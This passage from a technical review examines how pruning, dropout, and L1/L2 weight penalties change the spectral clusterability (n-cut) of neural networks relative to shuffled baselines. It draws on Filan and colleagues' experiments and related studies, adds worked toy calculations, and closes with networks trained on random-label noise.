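| Trained, after pruning | 8.88 | 74.0% |
| Shuffled copies of these | 9.18 | 76.5% |

Pruning lowered the n-cut much more than ordinary training did. The n-cut fell by about 1.4 between initialization and the end of pruning. It fell by about 1.1 in the shuffled copies, so roughly four fifths of the improvement comes from sparsity and the mix of weights. The remaining 0.3 comes from the arrangement of the weights. This is twice the gap of 0.15 before pruning, so both relative and absolute clusterability rose.

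Even so, about three quarters of a typical cluster's edge weight leads to other clusters, so these networks are far from dividing into separate parts. The shuffle test detects a slight tendency for strong connections to fall inside clusters, and pruned MLPs show it consistently on the two simpler datasets.

Pruning alone does not create the gap. When Filan and colleagues pruned networks that had failed to learn random labels, those networks scored about the same as their shuffled copies.

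### Which connections remain, and how strong they are

A pruned network could have a lower n-cut than its layer shuffles because its remaining connections form a pattern that divides well into clusters, or because the strongest of those connections lie inside clusters. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues used the topology-preserving shuffle, which permutes only the non-zero weights within each layer, so every connection stays in place but its strength changes. In an unpruned network, which has practically no zeros, this is the same as a layer shuffle.

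Suppose pruning removes the toy network's four weak weights and leaves two unconnected lanes, whose n-cut is 0. The four remaining weights all equal 1, so a topology-preserving shuffle changes nothing and every shuffled copy also has an n-cut of 0. A layer shuffle moves the zeros too, and only 14 of the 36 possible arrangements have an n-cut of 0. The pruned network's clusters therefore depend entirely on which neurons are connected. They depended entirely on the strengths of the weights before pruning, because each neuron was connected to every neuron in the next layer.

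Filan and colleagues applied both shuffles to representative pruned networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout. Filan draws three findings from the comparison:

- The trained networks had lower n-cuts than their topology-preserving shuffles, so the strengths of the remaining connections contribute to clusterability.
- The topology-preserving shuffles had lower n-cuts than the layer shuffles, so the pattern of connections contributes too. Pruning tends to remove the weights whose absence makes the network easier to divide.
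- With dropout, the topology-preserving shuffles had much lower n-cuts than the layer shuffles.

The pattern and the strengths are not independent causes, though, because pruning keeps the largest weights, so the pattern depends on where training put them. If strong weights already fell slightly more often inside groups than between them, removing the weak ones would turn that tendency into a pattern of present and missing connections. The second finding is therefore compatible with pruning only exposing groups that training had begun to form.

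The pattern also includes the number of connections each neuron keeps. For example, pruning is likely to remove many weights of the edge pixels in MNIST, because training barely changes them. A topology-preserving shuffle keeps these uneven connection counts, but a layer shuffle erases them, so the difference between the two kinds of shuffle could come partly from the counts and not from groups. Swapping connections within each layer, as Maslov and Sneppen did for whole networks, could test this, because a pruned MLP has plenty of room for new connections.

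### Changing the number of clusters

Neither 4 nor 12 clusters has any special justification, so Filan and colleagues repeated the test with 2, 4, 7 and 10. They again used ten pruned networks per dataset and 320 layer shuffles of each. Filan gives these averages for the networks trained without dropout:

| Clusters | MNIST: trained / shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Fashion-MNIST: trained / shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
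|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 / 0.330 | 0 of 10 | 0.319 / 0.313 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 / 2.042 | 7 of 10 | 1.880 / 1.992 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 / 4.710 | 10 of 10 | 4.351 / 4.613 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 / 7.397 | 10 of 10 | 6.975 / 7.257 | 9 of 10 |

With four or more clusters, the trained networks have n-cuts 2% to 6% below those of their shuffled copies. With two clusters this advantage disappears, and the copies score slightly better on average. The networks trained with dropout also failed the two-cluster test. Filan conjectures that the main result holds for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. The upper limit is needed because if every neuron is its own cluster, each contributes exactly 1 to the n-cut, so trained and shuffled networks with the same number of neurons must score the same.

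Filan does not explain the failure with two clusters, but the layered shape of an MLP suggests a reason. What follows is an inference from the published scores. The cheapest way to cut an MLP in two may be to separate its early layers from its late ones. Put the inputs and the first two hidden layers in one cluster, and the other two hidden layers and the outputs in the second. This severs only the connections between the second and third hidden layers. Suppose each of the network's five weight matrices has the same total absolute weight $w$. Each cluster then contains two whole matrices, whose weight counts twice because both ends of every connection are inside, and one end of the severed matrix. Its volume is $2 \times 2w + w = 5w$, so

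$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{w}{5w} + \frac{w}{5w} = 0.4 .$$

A layer shuffle doesn't change the total of each matrix, so this cut has the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffled copy. If the algorithm always chose this cut, no trained network could have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies.

The measured n-cuts are somewhat lower, between 0.31 and 0.33, but the matrices in a real network need not have equal total weight. When the two clusters have equal volumes, severing one matrix gives an n-cut of twice that matrix's share of the network's total weight. An n-cut of 0.33 therefore requires a share of one sixth instead of one fifth, a modest difference for matrices of such different sizes. The shuffled copies are stronger evidence because they have no learned groups but still reach 0.33, so the low n-cut must come from something that shuffling preserves.

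Untrained networks offer another check. Imagine that the algorithm first separates early layers from late ones, then divides each half at random into equal clusters. For $k$ clusters in total, the n-cut works out to

$$k - 2 + \text{n-cut of the first cut}.$$

If the first cut adds 0.4, the total is 2.4 for four clusters and 10.4 for twelve. Untrained MLPs score between 2.3 and 2.45 with four clusters and between 10.2 and 10.4 with twelve. Random divisions that ignored the layers would score about 3 and 11. Separating early layers from late ones thus accounts for most of the algorithm's advantage over random division in these networks.

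This explanation is only approximate, because if the boundary always ran exactly between two layers, all shuffled copies of a network would have the same n-cut. Their n-cuts vary by about 1%, and on average are slightly better than those of the trained networks. The algorithm probably moves some neurons across the boundary when their connections to the other side are stronger, and the shuffled copies may contain more such neurons. Listing the layers of the neurons in each cluster would show directly whether the boundary follows the layers.

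With four clusters, and assuming equal totals, the best division into groups of whole layers has an n-cut of 2.67, well above the 2.0 that the MNIST networks achieve. To reach 2.0, the algorithm has to split layers, so the arrangement of weights within each matrix begins to matter. Some boundaries may still run between early and late layers, so even when a network passes the shuffle test, its clusters may include successive stages of processing as well as parts that work in parallel.

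There is no known correct number of clusters for a network trained on MNIST. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) mainly used Boolean functions composed of simpler functions, whose structure is known. It trained networks on these functions, pruned both neurons and individual connections, and then searched the remaining network for a hierarchy of modules, which can be compared with the structure of the task. The study repeated this for networks of different depths and also applied its method to an MNIST task.

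## Networks trained with dropout

Engineers use dropout to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random selection of neurons at every training step, so a network can't rely on any one of them. At first sight, this should make the network harder to divide into groups. Suppose a neuron receives a total input of 1, in equal parts from $n$ other neurons, and dropout switches off each of those with probability one half. Most software doubles the remaining contributions to keep the average total at 1, but the total still varies between steps with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for a neuron that relies on four others and 0.1 for one that relies on a hundred. Training should therefore favor neurons that draw on many others, and such widely spread connections are hard to group. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives this reliance on many neurons as a reason to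 expect lower clusterability.

The experiments showed the reverse. The table gives the average n-cuts that Filan and colleagues found for pruned MLPs with 12 clusters.

| Pruned networks | N-cut | Shuffled copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 8.88 | 9.18 | 3% |
| MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 11% |

Dropout tripled the gap on MNIST, from 0.30 to 0.90. The shuffled copies scored slightly worse with dropout than without it, so the improvement comes entirely from where the weights are, not from a more uneven mix of weights. For Fashion-MNIST, the nearest comparison without dropout uses ten clusters and has a gap of 4%. The networks trained with dropout are still far from dividing into separate parts. On MNIST, the chance that a connection leads out of its cluster was 70%, compared with 77% in the copies.

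The most striking change was on CIFAR-10, where only one of the ten networks trained without dropout scored better than all its shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that with dropout, nine of ten scored better than all 320 copies. These networks were divided into four clusters and trained with a dropout rate of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the other two datasets. The 2020 paper does not explain why dropout has this effect.

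The baseline may partly explain this. The topology-preserving shuffles showed that the pattern of remaining connections matters a great deal in networks trained with dropout. If dropout and pruning leave some neurons with many connections and others with few, the n-cut could fall even if no new groups form.

### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found a similar effect with a different method. They measured how similar the neurons within a layer are and grouped them by similarity. In their first experiment, they trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They varied the dropout rate from 5% to 70% in some networks and the strength of an L1 or L2 penalty in others. They kept the 249 networks that classified at least 80% of the test images correctly.

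They used four measures of similarity. Two "upstream" measures concern how a neuron responds to the input, and two "downstream" measures concern its effect on the output.

| Measure | Family | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changes to either one affect the same outputs |
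| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the training loss depends on the activation of the other |

All four measures ignore signs, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions also count as similar. Each measure has a second version that corrects for the overall size of a neuron's values, which stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating. For each of the eight resulting measures, the researchers searched for the division of a layer with the highest modularity. The search also determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six.

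Each of these groups lies within a single layer, but clusters in a weight graph have to span layers to score well. Both methods can therefore indicate that dropout makes a network more clusterable even if they find different groups.

Dropout raised modularity far more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The effect was strongest for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. In deeper networks, the difference between dropout and the penalties was even larger for the upstream measures. In wider networks, dropout still raised modularity more than the penalties did, but the difference was much smaller.

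The number of groups hardly changed, so the rise came from a larger difference between similarity within groups and similarity between groups. The researchers concluded that dropout makes the neurons in a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another that is dropped. They suggested that this might also explain the result of Filan and colleagues. They warned that this kind of modularity "has little to do with the common-sense definition of a 'module.'"

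The contrast alone doesn't prove that neurons became copies, though. Suppose a layer has four large groups of equal size, with an average similarity of $a$ within groups and $b$ between them. The modularity is then approximately

$$\frac{a}{a+3b} - \frac14 .$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, this is 0.15. It rises to 0.32 if either $a$ doubles, because the neurons within each group have become more alike, or $b$ halves, because the groups have become less similar to each other. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the similarities themselves or measuring redundancy directly.

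The study's main finding was that the upstream and downstream measures group neurons differently. Measures from the same family usually produced similar groups, but the groups from different families had very little in common. A layer may have several very different divisions that score almost equally well, which could have explained this result, so the researchers also computed the modularity of one measure's groups under another measure. The same split between the families appeared. It also persisted in the wider and deeper networks, although training slightly increased the similarity between the families' groups.

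A neuron's incoming weights help determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights help determine what it affects, but the weight graph treats both as ordinary edges. This makes it harder to infer neurons' functions from the graph. If neurons that respond to similar inputs have different effects, spectral clustering has to compromise between grouping them by input and by effect, and the n-cut doesn't indicate which grouping the result resembles.

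### Copies of the same computation

There is more direct evidence that dropout produces redundancy. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), Proca, Rosas and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two logic tasks. One was to copy the first of two inputs and ignore the second. The other was XOR, in which the answer depends on whether the two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone.

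They then split the information that pairs of neurons carry about the next layer into redundant information, which each neuron supplies separately, unique information, which only one supplies, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, redundancy in the hidden layers increased significantly on both tasks. The networks also tolerated more damage after training. On the copying task, the researchers could remove over half of the neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before performance suffered. XOR networks remained fragile when they lost their synergistic neurons, even with dropout.

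The forum post *superposition and dropout* describes a related result in toy models. Dropout generally reduced superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The post attributes the reduction to the redundancy that dropout requires, and reports an exception when features differ in importance and are often active.

Redundancy also resolves the puzzle about spreading. A neuron can reduce its risk from dropout by drawing on many others only if they carry the information it needs, so it benefits from drawing on several copies of a useful neuron but not on an arbitrary selection of neurons.

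Copies can lower the n-cut relative to a layer shuffle even if the network has no learned groups. The toy network from earlier shows how, although this argument is an inference and not a published result. If every neuron in a randomly chosen one of its 36 shuffles is replaced with $m$ copies, each connection becomes $m^2$ connections of the same weight. For a division that keeps all copies of a neuron together, the weight cut and the cluster volumes both grow by a factor of $m^2$, so the n-cut doesn't change. The lowest n-cut is therefore still 0.52 or less on average. A layer shuffle of the enlarged network scatters the strong weights, so a neuron's copies no longer have matching weights. With many copies, the strong and weak connections even out, and the lowest n-cut approaches 1.0, the value for a network with equal weights. The enlarged network would then have a much lower n-cut than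 its shuffles, even though duplication is its only regularity.

The post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* goes further and argues that redundant systems have to be modular. The toy network with equal weights is a counterexample. Its two hidden neurons are exact copies of each other, but its best n-cut is 1.0 because both connect equally to everything. Copies make a network easier to divide only if there are several sets of them and each set has its own strong connections.

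### Groups that depend on each other

Another conjecture is that dropout produces groups of neurons that depend mostly on their own members. Dropping a neuron disturbs every neuron it feeds, and a network with few connections between groups would keep most of that disturbance inside one group.

Consistent with this, Proca and colleagues found that dropout reduced the information their networks kept about the irrelevant second input on the copying task. They suggest that irrelevant information can harm performance under dropout because the neuron that normally counteracts it may be missing. If so, training would tend to weaken connections from neurons that carry no useful information.

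But the same pressure could also create connections. In the comments on *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a reader suggested that dropout might just be a penalty on connections. The post's author thought this possible but replied that neurons might equally form more connections, to hedge against losing a critical one. The calculation with $1/\sqrt{n}$ favors hedging whenever useful alternatives exist. Strong mutual dependence also fits poorly with the measurements of Proca and colleagues. Neurons that are useful only together carry synergistic information, and on the copying task, networks trained with dropout had fewer synergistic neurons and relied on them less.

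### Noise that grows with activity

Dropout can also be seen as noise. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested which kinds of noise make a network split into parts. Their task has a known correct division. The network receives four independent numbers and must return four, each a different nonlinear function of one input:

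$$y_i = f_i(x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 4 .$$

An ideal network would handle each function in a separate channel. An MLP can also solve the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them again later, and there are far more solutions of this kind.

The researchers trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and added random noise to each neuron's activation $h$, with variance proportional to $|h|^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise doesn't depend on $h$. With $\alpha = 1$, its variance is proportional to $|h|$, as in a Poisson process, a common model of how biological neurons fire. With $\alpha = 2$, its standard deviation is proportional to $|h|$, so the noise is multiplicative.

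To detect modules, they computed the cosine similarity between the absolute incoming weights of every pair of neurons in a layer. This similarity is 1 if two neurons draw on the previous layer in the same proportions and 0 if they share no inputs. They then computed the eigenvalues of the similarity graph's normalized Laplacian. For example, four groups with no inputs in common give four eigenvalues of zero, so a large gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues indicates four modules. This method estimates the number of modules from the weights, whereas Filan and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at 12.

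The gap was large with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ but not with $\alpha = 0$. A linear network trained to reproduce its four inputs didn't become modular even with multiplicative noise, so the noise was not enough without a nonlinearity.

For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues derived how much squared error the noise adds on average. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, the added error is

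$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the activations disappear from the formula, leaving only a penalty on squared weights, which mixing the channels doesn't increase. With a larger $\alpha$, strong outgoing connections are penalized more when they come from active neurons. When the researchers removed the noise and added a version of this sum for deeper networks to the training loss, the modules still appeared. The randomness is therefore unnecessary if training includes the penalty it produces. The modules were weaker with nonlinear functions that level off for large inputs. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

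Mixing is fragile under dropout because it can rely on neurons' contributions cancelling. Suppose two hidden neurons both carry the second input, each with an activation of 3, and feed the first output with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the output is correct, but if one neuron drops out, the output is wrong by about 3. A network with separate channels doesn't rely on cancellation, so it avoids this error.

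Dropout resembles the multiplicative noise more than the Poisson noise. It changes an activation $h$ by $-h$ with probability $p$, so the mean squared change, $p h^2$, grows with the square of the activation. Qian and colleagues also trained a network with 5% dropout on the four functions, and its connections became modular. So when a task has separate parts, dropout can lead a network to separate them into groups with distinct roles.

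Applying this to the MNIST networks is an inference, because nobody knows whether recognizing digits divides into independent functions, and Qian and colleagues did not prune their networks, compute n-cuts, or compare the networks with shuffled copies. The amount of noise also differs. At a dropout rate of 0.5, with the surviving activations doubled, the standard deviation of the noise equals the activation. In the main experiments on the four functions, the multiplicative noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the activation. Stronger noise made the modules in small networks clearer, but it also made the networks less accurate.

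None of these experiments isolates the cause of the lower n-cuts, and the proposed causes could all operate at once, but some would be easy to test separately. If duplicate neurons are responsible, merging neurons with nearly identical weights should remove most of the extra gap between a network and its shuffles. If the growth of noise with activity is responsible, replacing dropout with multiplicative noise of the same variance should preserve the effect, while noise of constant variance should not. If uneven neuron strengths are responsible, the extra gap should vanish when shuffling preserves each neuron's incoming and outgoing strength.

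## Networks trained with L1 and L2 penalties

Dropout made MLPs more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but penalties on the size of the weights can improve the first measure while reversing the second. Such a penalty adds one of these terms to the training loss:

$$\text{L1: } \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \lambda \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

With either penalty, a weight stays large only if it improves the network's predictions enough to offset the penalty. The L1 penalty pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights of little use end up at or very near zero. The L2 penalty's pull is proportional to the weight, so it mainly restrains large weights. Filan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both penalties in their MLPs.

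On MNIST, the L1 penalty lowered the n-cut of unpruned MLPs from 10.02 to 9.06, a much larger reduction than with dropout, but shuffled copies of the L1-trained networks averaged 6.50. After pruning, the trained networks scored 10.06 and their shuffled copies 2.72. These scores correspond to an 84% chance that a connection leads out of its cluster in the trained networks and a 23% chance in the copies. The trained networks still classified 98% of the test images correctly.

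The same reversal appeared in every image classifier trained with an L1 penalty alone. VGG here means the version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

| L1 penalty | Before pruning: trained / shuffled | After pruning: trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 9.06 / 6.50 | 10.06 / 2.72 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 8.41 / 7.21 | 9.94 / 4.59 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.31 / 5.30 | 9.31 / 3.05 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 9.98 / 7.49 | 10.28 / 8.62 |
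| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 5.29 / 2.07 | 4.70 / 0.74 |

Filan and colleagues trained five networks for each entry, and none had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The VGG networks have by far the lowest n-cuts, so they look the most clusterable in absolute terms, but their shuffled copies have even lower n-cuts.

### Fragments in the shuffled copies

A network with randomly placed weights probably divides so cleanly because a few large weights form small groups that are almost disconnected from the rest of the network. This is an inference from the scores, but a small example shows that it could produce differences of the right size.

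A hypothetical layer connects 100 inputs to 100 neurons. Of its 10,000 weights, 20 equal 1 and the rest equal 0.001. Training has put the strong weights in one block, so that 4 inputs connect strongly to the same 5 neurons. With 12 clusters, one can hold the whole block, and only 2% of its edge weight goes to other clusters. The other eleven must divide up nodes that all connect equally weakly, and each has about 91% of its edge weight going to other clusters. The n-cut of this division is about 10.1, and the eigenvalues of the Laplacian show that no division into 12 clusters has an n-cut below 10.

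Now shuffle the layer. The 20 strong weights rarely share an input or a neuron, so they form about 16 separate fragments, most of them just one input and one neuron. Each node in such a pair has one connection of weight 1 and 99 weak ones with a total weight of 0.099, so the pair loses 0.099/1.099 of its edge weight, or 9%. Eleven clusters can take one pair each. The twelfth takes everything else and loses about 5%. The n-cut is then

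$$11 \times 0.09 + 0.05 \approx 1.0 .$$

The two layers contain the same weights, but the trained layer scores ten times as high as the shuffled one. Eleven of the shuffled layer's twelve clusters contain only two nodes each, and the last contains the other 178, so its low score doesn't mean that it has twelve substantial parts. The trained layer has structure despite its high score. Splitting it into just two clusters, the block and the rest, gives an n-cut of 0.07.

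Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, studied such fragments in sparse random graphs. Their basic case is a group of $g$ nodes that $g-1$ edges join into a tree, with one further edge to the rest of the graph. If all edges have equal weight, the group's volume is $2g-1$, and the share of its edge weight that leaves is

$$\frac{1}{2g-1}.$$

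If a fragment is a tree joined to the rest of the graph by one edge, and all edges have equal weight, it adds 0.33 to the n-cut if it has two nodes, 0.20 if it has three and 0.09 if it has six. Zhang and Rohe proved that if enough nodes have few connections, the expected number of these fragments grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Spectral clustering then tends to pick out the fragments and miss larger divisions. Eleven two-node fragments would add 3.7 to the n-cut and eleven three-node fragments would add 2.2, so fragments of this size could account for the n-cut of 2.72 in the shuffled MNIST networks.

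However, the theorem assumes unweighted graphs without layers, and a pruned MLP still has about 44 connections per neuron. Its shuffled copies can break into fragments only if a few of those connections carry nearly all the weight. An L1 penalty plausibly has that effect. Filan notes, about a different experiment, that more weights near zero make it easier to cut light edges while keeping heavy ones. Listing the cluster sizes in the shuffled copies would show whether they break into fragments.

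If this account is right, the reversal is little evidence of whether an L1 penalty makes a network's function more or less modular. When Lange and colleagues grouped units by function, weight penalties changed modularity only modestly.

### The L2 penalty in three architectures

The effect of the L2 penalty depended on the architecture and on pruning. The numbers in brackets are how many of the five networks scored better than all 50 of their copies.

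| L2 penalty | Before pruning: trained / shuffled | After pruning: trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 9.64 / 9.39 (1) | 8.34 / 8.60 (3) |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 9.47 / 9.19 (0) | 8.52 / 8.75 (3) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 8.05 / 10.25 (5) | 10.75 / 9.76 (0) |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 9.30 / 10.58 (5) | 10.45 / 9.98 (0) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.55 / 2.10 (0) | 8.70 / 1.73 (0) |

In MLPs, the penalties make only small differences, and the direction depends on whether the networks were pruned. Pruned MNIST networks trained with a penalty had a lower n-cut than those trained without one (8.34 compared with 8.88). But both groups were below their shuffled copies by about the same amount, and only three of the five networks trained with a penalty had a lower n-cut than all of their copies.

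The small CNNs show the largest positive effect of either penalty on an image classifier. Without a penalty, the unpruned MNIST networks scored 10.69 and their shuffled copies 10.67. The L2 penalty lowered the trained networks' score by 2.6 but the copies' score by only 0.4, so most of the improvement came from how the weights were arranged. Pruning erased this improvement, and the networks scored worse than their copies.

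The penalty hardly changed the score of the trained VGG networks, but their shuffled copies scored extremely low, averaging 2.10. The penalty explains only part of this, because the shuffled copies of VGG networks trained without any penalty or dropout already averaged only 3.82.

One way it could have done so is by switching off channels. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained CNNs with batch normalization and counted the filters (the weights that produce one channel) that never responded to any training image. With an L2 penalty and Adam, the training algorithm that Filan and colleagues also used, about 70% of the filters in their basic CNN were inactive on CIFAR-10, compared with almost none without the penalty. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the task loss rarely updates a filter that responds to few images, while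 the penalty shrinks it at every step. Adam strengthens this effect because it enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients.

Batch normalization complicates the comparison. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) cites a finding that L1 and L2 penalties fail to prune networks with batch normalization, because the normalization can rescale a layer's output and undo the penalty. Likewise, if a penalty halves all the weights of a channel, the channel's standard deviation also halves, so dividing the weights by it leaves the edges of the weight graph unchanged. A penalty can still switch off a channel if it also shrinks the learned factor $\gamma$, so whether the VGG networks lost channels this way may depend on which parameters the penalty covered.

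Inactive channels alone wouldn't fragment the shuffled copies. Suppose 70% of the channels were inactive in each of two adjacent layers of 512. All the strong edges would then run between the remaining 30%, and a shuffle would give each channel about $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 512 = 46$ strong edges. That is far too many for the copies to split into small fragments, unless the strong edges also differ greatly in weight.

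### Trained networks that split off tiny groups

In Filan and colleagues' experiments, MLPs trained with an L2 penalty occasionally had an n-cut near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. The researchers thought such a score did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero.

That judgment is reasonable, but it makes the L2 results harder to interpret. The five MLPs in each condition are not a random sample of what the penalty produces, and "occasionally" makes it unclear how many networks the researchers discarded. They also replaced trained networks that broke into fragments but kept shuffled copies that did so in the baseline. This raises the average for the trained networks and can make them look less clusterable relative to their copies than an unfiltered sample would.

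The rule would also miss milder cases. An n-cut near zero requires almost all twelve clusters to be nearly disconnected, but even a few detached groups lower the score considerably. In the small CNNs trained on MNIST without a penalty, each cluster contributes about 0.89 to the n-cut. If three tiny groups split off and contributed almost nothing, the total from the other nine clusters would be about 8.0, close to the 8.05 scored by the networks trained with an L2 penalty.

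This may be a coincidence, but it would also explain why pruning erased the effect. Because the n-cut divides by volume, a group of channels joined by tiny weights can score as well as one joined by large weights. Pruning would remove those tiny weights and drop the channels from the graph, so all twelve clusters would have to come from the rest of the network. The score would then return to roughly its old level, and it did rise to 10.75. The strongest positive result for the L2 penalty could therefore come from a few nearly unused channels, which could again be checked by looking at the cluster sizes.

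Filan and colleagues conclude that the two penalties have irregular effects, and that some of the resulting networks are "spuriously clusterable" and others "remarkably unclusterable".

A better remedy than retraining would treat trained and shuffled networks alike. Zhang and Rohe analyze a version of spectral clustering that first adds a weak edge between every pair of nodes, with a total added weight of $\tau$ per node. In a large graph, the share of edge weight leaving a tree-shaped fragment of $g$ nodes becomes approximately

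$$\frac{1 + \tau g}{2g - 1 + \tau g} .$$

With $\tau = 2$, the share for six nodes rises from 9% to 57%, so cutting off the fragment no longer gives a good score. Large groups of well-connected nodes keep nearly the same score. Zhang and Rohe tested the method on 37 real networks by hiding half of the edges, dividing the network with the other half, and scoring the division on the hidden edges. Ordinary spectral clustering sometimes chose groups with no internal edges among the hidden ones, so it had fitted noise. The version with added edges did not overfit in this way. For an MLP, one would add the weak edges only between adjacent layers.

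### Do blank inputs explain the reversal?

An L1 penalty doesn't always give the shuffled copies lower n-cuts than the trained networks. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers, the networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies with either penalty.

| Polynomial networks | Before pruning: trained / shuffled | After pruning: trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
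| No penalty | 9.81 / 10.19 (5) | 8.01 / 9.30 (5) |
| L1 | 9.21 / 9.28 (3) | 6.67 / 8.47 (5) |
| L2 | 8.12 / 9.87 (5) | 8.44 / 9.80 (5) |

With pruning, the L1 penalty widened the gap from 1.3 to 1.8. It also raised the networks' average test error from 0.024 to 0.192.

Both inputs of the polynomial networks vary all the time, whereas the edge pixels of MNIST images are almost always black. Ordinary training barely changes the weights of these edge pixels, but an L1 penalty drives them to zero because they do nothing to improve the predictions. The first layer contains half of the network's weights, and its strong weights then belong mostly to the central pixels. A shuffle spreads these strong weights over all 784 inputs and could leave many inputs with only one or two strong connections, which is how fragments arise.

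The penalty itself is less likely than blank inputs to concentrate the strong weights on a few neurons. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared ordinary L1 and L2 penalties with a penalty on whole groups of weights, such as all the outgoing weights of a neuron. At comparable accuracy, the networks trained with the group penalty needed far fewer neurons in every layer. An ordinary L1 penalty thus leaves the remaining weights spread over more neurons than the task requires, so any strong concentration would have to come from something else.

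However, the small CNNs are evidence against this explanation. Their graph leaves out the input layer, and a convolutional filter uses the same weights at the edge of an image as in the middle, so no weight in the graph belongs to a blank pixel. The L1 penalty still had the same effect on them. When trained on MNIST, they scored 10.31 before pruning, and their shuffled copies scored 5.30. Blank inputs may contribute to the reversal in MLPs, but the reversal can occur without them.

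Blank borders probably don't fully explain why the copies of the pruned MLPs scored higher on Fashion-MNIST (4.59) than on MNIST (2.72), even though clothing fills more of the picture than digits do. The difference is even larger in the CNNs (8.62 compared with 3.05), where the borders have no weights of their own.

How much of the network the task needs may matter more. Classifying digits is easy and requires only ten outputs, so an L1 penalty can shrink most of the weights without much loss of accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is harder, and the polynomial networks have to compute 512 outputs, each of which needs its own connections. More weights then have to stay large, so the shuffled copies are less likely to break into disconnected pieces. Mehta and colleagues found a similar pattern with the L2 penalty. The share of inactive filters fell from about 70% on CIFAR-10 to 47% on CIFAR-100, which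 has ten times as many classes. It also fell from 70% to 57% when they placed the same kinds of rendered objects on cluttered backgrounds instead of plain ones.

Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would add several hundred constant inputs to the polynomial task, which would supply blank inputs without making the task easier. The other would crop the borders of the MNIST images, which would remove most of the blank inputs while leaving the digits just as easy to classify.

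## Networks trained on random labels and on divisible tasks

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on pure noise to test whether training sorts weights into groups whatever the data, or only when a network learns something. They also designed tasks with separable parts to see whether a network divides more cleanly when its task can be divided.

### Training on noise

The noise images had 28 × 28 pixels, each with an independent random brightness, and each image had a random label from 0 to 9. The researchers ran three experiments, each with ten networks trained without dropout and ten with it.

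- **Unlearnable data:** The networks trained on 60,000 noise images for the usual 20 epochs, then for 20 more with pruning. They never classified the training images better than chance, so their weights changed but they learned nothing.
- **Long training:** The networks trained on 60,000 noise images for 1,000 epochs, in case groups only need more time to form. The researchers describe this as training without pruning, but they also give scores for pruned networks. Accuracy stayed at chance.
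- **Memorization:** The networks trained on only 3,000 noise images, in the same order every time, for 100 epochs and then for 100 more with pruning. Without dropout, they learned every label by heart.

| Noise images | Dropout | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | After pruning: trained / shuffled | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000, 20 epochs | no | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 / 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
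| 60,000, 20 epochs | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.31 / 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, 1,000 epochs | no | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 / 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, 1,000 epochs | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.30 / 9.31 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000, memorization | no | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 / 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000, memorization | yes | 21% | 10.22 | 8.82 / 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

Before pruning, the networks that learned nothing had the same n-cuts as untrained networks, between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered their n-cuts to about 9.3, but their shuffled copies scored the same, so sparsity and the distribution of weights explain the whole drop. Each network that memorized its labels without dropout had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

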